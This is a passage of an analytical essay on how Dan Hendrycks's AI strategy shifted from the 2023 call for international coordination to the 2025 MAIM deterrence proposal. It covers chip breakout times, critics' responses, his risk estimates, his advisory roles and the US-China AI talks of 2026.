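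Hendrycks's view of information security also changed. In 2023 he and his colleagues thought that laboratories might eventually need to match or exceed the security of the best government agencies, since the thieves could be foreign states. His 2025 commentary puts protection against terrorists and disloyal employees first, and calls protection against states "arguably much less crucial". Such protection would be extremely difficult, and the expense would hold back American companies. It also matters for deterrence, because rivals could not check a laboratory that no foreign spy could penetrate, and they might assume the worst.

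### Competing without racing

These changes create a problem for the strategy, because the paper warns of a race for dominance while advising states to strengthen themselves with the technology they are racing to build. Hendrycks and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of project. A state that spreads AI through its economy and armed forces becomes stronger, but its rivals can tolerate that, as they tolerate one another's tanks and aircraft. MAIM is meant to deter only the second kind, a bid for strategic monopoly, which would leave rivals unable to defend themselves at all.

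The distinction between competitiveness and a bid for monopoly makes sense at the extremes. No government would risk war over a bank's chatbot, but none could ignore an openly declared plan to build superintelligence first. However, the two use many of the same tools. The strategy lists drones and cyberweapons among possible "superweapons", advances that could call nuclear deterrence into question. A drone that spots artillery is an ordinary military improvement, but years of routine upgrades could give an army a swarm able to find and destroy every mobile missile launcher, which would threaten a rival's survival.

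Chips present the same difficulty. Arms control experts use "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to turn a civilian nuclear program into a bomb. In a hypothetical case, an intelligence recursion takes 12 million chip-months of computing, and rivals need four months to notice and respond. A country with 1 million AI chips in commercial use would need a year if it diverted them all, which leaves its rivals eight months to spare. With 4 million chips it would need three months, and would finish a month before they could act. The extra chips make rivals less safe even if the country bought them for hospitals and banks. If inspectors could limit the country to using a quarter of the 4 million chips for the recursion, it would again take a year. This kind of competitiveness is therefore much safer with inspections.

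AI research may be the hardest case. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated research as a red line, but companies have commercial reasons to approach it. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they could approach the line while seeing their work as product development, and American intelligence agencies would have to guess whether the Chinese state saw it the same way.

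Even a perfectly clear line would leave part of the 2023 argument unaddressed. MAIM is meant to deter bids for monopoly, so it would not deter a flash war between militaries that automate only to keep up with one another. The recommendation to integrate AI "carefully" does address that risk, but the 2023 overview had argued that competition erodes this kind of care.

Whether competitiveness feeds the race therefore depends on the measure. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and Hendrycks and colleagues cited Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the subject when discussing the arms race. Legal duties for AI agents create no such dilemma, and neither does help for workers who lose their jobs to automation, which the strategy recommends for political stability. American chip factories pose little threat to rivals if they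 replace Taiwanese production, but more if they add to the total supply that a government could divert. Cyber offense and faster command systems worsen the dilemma most, because they are valued for what they could do to an opponent. A state that wants those advantages without a race needs its rival to accept limits on them too. The understanding Bessent described, in which both sides keep humans involved in military decisions, would be one such limit if each government could verify the other's compliance.

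## Continuity or shift: how critics, supporters and Hendrycks describe it

The two texts may differ for at least three reasons. Hendrycks may have changed his mind about the danger or about what governments will agree to, or he may have presented much the same argument to a new audience. Reactions to *Superintelligence Strategy* are little help in choosing among these reasons, because supporters and critics have mostly judged the 2025 paper by itself.

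### Supporters and critics

Varun Krovi directs the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's center. In the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Krovi called the paper's recommendations bolder, smarter and easier to put into practice than any earlier plan for protecting the country as AI advances. Krovi's argument is based on the balance of power between nations and on American leadership. It does not mention extinction, the subject of the center's famous statement two years earlier, or say whether the new strategy continues the old one or replaces it. Because the praise comes from a sister organization, it is weak evidence of how outsiders received the paper.

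The journalist Robert Wright was more critical in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, which accompanied an interview with Hendrycks on the day the paper appeared. Wright argues that deterrence of this kind is stable only if each government knows which of its actions the other finds threatening, and that American officials have historically been bad at this. His main example is the export controls on AI chips, which he says Hendrycks and his two co-authors support. He argues that when China could buy the best chips made in Taiwan, a war that wrecked the factories would have hurt China too, but now that it can get them only on the black market, it has less to lose. He adds that, by the paper's own logic, the danger is even greater, because a China that was falling behind might want the factories destroyed as an end in itself.

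China has other reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan, so the controls remove only one deterrent. But the example shows how a policy that Americans regard as defensive could make China more willing to fight. Wright wants the two countries to start a serious dialogue and agree on rules for AI. Hendrycks recommended something similar in 2023, though Wright does not make the comparison.

Supporters of a treaty object instead to the 2025 paper's description of a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". One early reader worried in an online post that this would lead others to conclude that diplomacy was not worth trying. This reader, too, considered only the 2025 paper. The objection is partly unfair, because the paper does propose talks and inspections. Still, the difficulty of enforcing a treaty is as much a reason to work on enforcement as to give up on the treaty, and a busy official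 may remember only that the experts had ruled one out.

The paper also looks like less of a departure the more of it one reads as prediction. Someone can expect great powers to sabotage each other's AI projects, and regret that they will, without contradicting the 2023 overview. Advice to prepare the cyberattacks is harder to reconcile with it. Hendrycks has stressed the prediction. On the Lawfare podcast two weeks after publication, he said he was describing "where the world might be at later" and did not claim that China was already thinking in these terms.

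### His estimate of the danger

In a 2023 profile in Time, Hendrycks said that "competitive pressures are the largest risk factor". He expected militaries to recognize the importance of AI and start an arms race unless there was strong international coordination. He gave such a race an 80 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

By March 2025 Hendrycks sounded less pessimistic. In the podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he put the chance of a catastrophe at "more like 50-50", down from about 80 percent some years before.

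The figures in the Time profile and the later podcast measure different things, so the drop between them doesn't necessarily mean that Hendrycks had come to think an AI race less deadly. The Time figure assumes that an arms race happens, while the podcast figure covers every way that things could go badly. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is still 80 percent with a race and is 20 percent without one. Someone who is certain there will be a race then puts the overall chance at 80 percent, while someone who thinks a race is as likely as not puts it at 50 percent, the average of the two. The whole drop could therefore come from greater hope of avoiding a race. The only reason Hendrycks gave, that "there's more of a strategy now", supports this reading. He also said that the estimate was very uncertain and that the next few months could change it.

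Hendrycks's view of companies hardly changed. He told Time that the corporate laboratories were "potentially a bit of a distraction" from the military race. He told Kevin Frazier, the Lawfare host, that competition largely determines what companies do, and he compared the public's interest in their leaders to celebrity gossip. He thought campaigners might at best get a company to spend another 1 percent of its budget on safety, and would do better to pressure governments.

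The 2023 overview repeatedly describes companies cutting corners to keep up, but by 2025 Hendrycks was more relaxed about this and said that people exaggerate the conflict between safety and competitiveness. Testing a chatbot for catastrophic misuse takes about a week, he said, and the safeguards are easy to add. His claim covered chatbot misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but not control of a superintelligence. He allowed that AI agents could bring a real tradeoff, mainly because their makers might have to pay for the harm the agents do. He also still cited the worry of Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he described as the three most cited AI researchers, that humans might lose control of an intelligence recursion.

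He had also added a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to the dangers he warned about. He said many forecasters put the chance of an invasion this decade at 20 percent or more, and he called this "a clear loss condition that we're sleepwalking into". The "we" here is the United States, whereas his 2023 warnings were nearly always about humanity losing.

### What he expects governments to accept

Hendrycks told Frazier that he assumed companies would advance AI as fast as they could and did not expect them to stop voluntarily. He hoped states would compete over robots, chips and drones and leave superintelligence alone.

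When Frazier asked why the paper had come out then, Hendrycks said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were improving very quickly. He also said that China had nearly caught up, so the United States could no longer assume that a Manhattan Project would keep it ahead.

These are good reasons to reject an American attempt at monopoly, but they don't explain why an international agreement, his main remedy in 2023, should have become less promising. Two evenly matched rivals arguably have more reason to bargain than two unequal ones, since neither can count on winning. Hendrycks did not tell Frazier that he had lost faith in treaties, so readers have to infer that part of the shift from the paper.

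Hendrycks still thought the United States and China could work together to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, as a precedent for inspections. He said most of the reduction in risk would come from how the United States, China and Russia dealt with one another, not necessarily through the United Nations.

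The earlier hopes had been modest too. When both countries moved to regulate generative AI in the summer of 2023, the Center for AI Safety said in a newsletter that it hoped this was a sign they could "eventually coordinate". By 2025, the main change was in how Hendrycks expected coordination to come about. He now thought states would hold back because they feared sabotage, and that agreements would build on that fear.

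In the interview with Wright, Hendrycks denied that this made the strategy aggressive. He said he did not view the paper as "very hawkish" and that in some ways it made fun of attempts to take over the world by building a superintelligence. He said he was not trying to topple the Chinese government or crush a superpower. Wright answered that the policies Hendrycks favored seemed to do just that. Hendrycks has the stronger argument on a Manhattan Project, since the paper's sharpest criticism is of an American plan. Wright's doubt is harder to dismiss on chips, because a person can sincerely oppose domination and still support measures that look like it from Beijing.

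### A Washington audience

Hendrycks's audience shifted toward national security officials. He told Frazier that he had visited the Eisenhower building in Washington, where much of the president's staff works, the week before, and that the national security establishment had received the paper well. He wanted officials to know the strategy in advance, so that it would be "the main thing lying around" when AI suddenly became urgent. He said he had chosen the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD. The Washington Times (2025) reported the same month that he had warned listeners of its national security podcast about a new technological Cold War.

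Hendrycks probably chose the new language for Washington, but his advice on military AI also changed, which a new audience alone would not explain.

### Advisory work and co-authors

In 2023 Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Time reported that he held no equity and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. Shortly before he joined, his center's newsletter had warned that a new Musk company would intensify competition among developers, and he stood by the warning afterward. He said Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". He was still an adviser in March 2025, when he mentioned the role to Frazier while arguing that safeguards are cheap.

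ChinaTalk's *Is there a stable state the US and China can hope for*, the introduction to a podcast interview about the strategy, describes him as an adviser to Scale AI as well, which was his co-author Wang's company. The terms that Time reported are for xAI and don't cover Scale AI.

Neither Frazier nor Wright's written commentary connects these roles to the change in Hendrycks's framing. The online critic of the moratorium passage said the paper's recommendations sounded lucrative for certain companies, but named none and offered no evidence.

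The xAI role is a poor explanation because Hendrycks already had it when he told Time that the world needed strong international coordination. The interests of his co-authors are harder to rule out. A company that sells data to AI developers would do better under a strategy that lets ordinary development continue than under a moratorium. But the same strategy encourages states to sabotage the most ambitious AI projects, which no developer or supplier would welcome. Such interests are a reason to read the paper carefully, but their existence does not show that they shaped it.

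### The US-China dialogue and the debate on slowing down

The US and Chinese governments began to talk directly about AI in 2026. After a summit in Beijing in May, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and China's foreign ministry announced that the countries had agreed to a dialogue. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reported both statements, and also that American officials thought the talks were possible because the United States was ahead.

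Xi raised the subject again when he visited the White House in September. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, cited by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, he told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The White House said the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) said that the next round of talks would be in November and that the two sides would also set up a communication channel for AI.

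Hendrycks had expected the superpowers to cooperate on misuse, so the talks fit that part of his strategy. The American explanation for them fits less well. Officials credited their country's lead, but Hendrycks had told Frazier that the two countries were "roughly tied" on almost everything except chips, and MAIM relies on each side being vulnerable to the other. A dialogue and a communication channel are also far less than the verified, enforceable agreements in the 2023 overview.

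Hendrycks shares the byline on *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter issue that covered the September summit. These newsletters mainly summarize news, so his byline on a report of the talks is not an endorsement of their terms.

The same caution applies to proposals for slowing AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran a June 2026 issue, also under his name, on Anthropic's proposal that the whole industry slow down together. In November, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead.

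Hendrycks's 2025 remarks count against both camps, because he did not expect companies to stop and thought the differences between their safety efforts mattered little. The remarks count less against a slowdown that governments impose on every company at once, since no company would then fall behind the others by complying. But these are inferences from older remarks, and he may think differently after a year and a half of rapid progress.

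### Utilitarians as an insider threat

His own September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, *Suicidal Compassion*, concerns another threat. In it, he argues against total utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across all beings that can feel. If AIs could feel, and could turn a given amount of energy into more pleasure than humans can, the theory might favor giving them the resources that humans need to live. Hendrycks argues that many people who shape AI at the leading companies lean toward this view, and that they might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a vast population of happy AIs.

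The evidence for this is thin. The essay relies on a single estimate, from Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior. The essay also concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It says utilitarians are most concentrated at Anthropic, a competitor of xAI.

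Hendrycks described the same underlying fear, that AIs will displace humanity, in his 2023 paper on natural selection. In that paper, competition would displace humans even though nobody wanted it, whereas the newer concern is that some people might choose it. The newer concern is hard to reconcile with his remark to Frazier that competition largely dictates what companies do, which would leave little room for their employees' philosophy. Both could be true if competition determines how fast a company builds its models but leaves the staff free to decide what values to give them.

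The essay does not discuss China, the race or a slowdown, but its proposed remedy is relevant to all three. Hendrycks suggests that once AIs can do most AI research, companies will depend less on their employees, and the US government could block the utilitarians' influence. Fully automated research is also the red line he has proposed for deterrence. If the US government tightened its control over American AI companies as they neared that line, China might well see this as the start of the Manhattan Project he had warned against.
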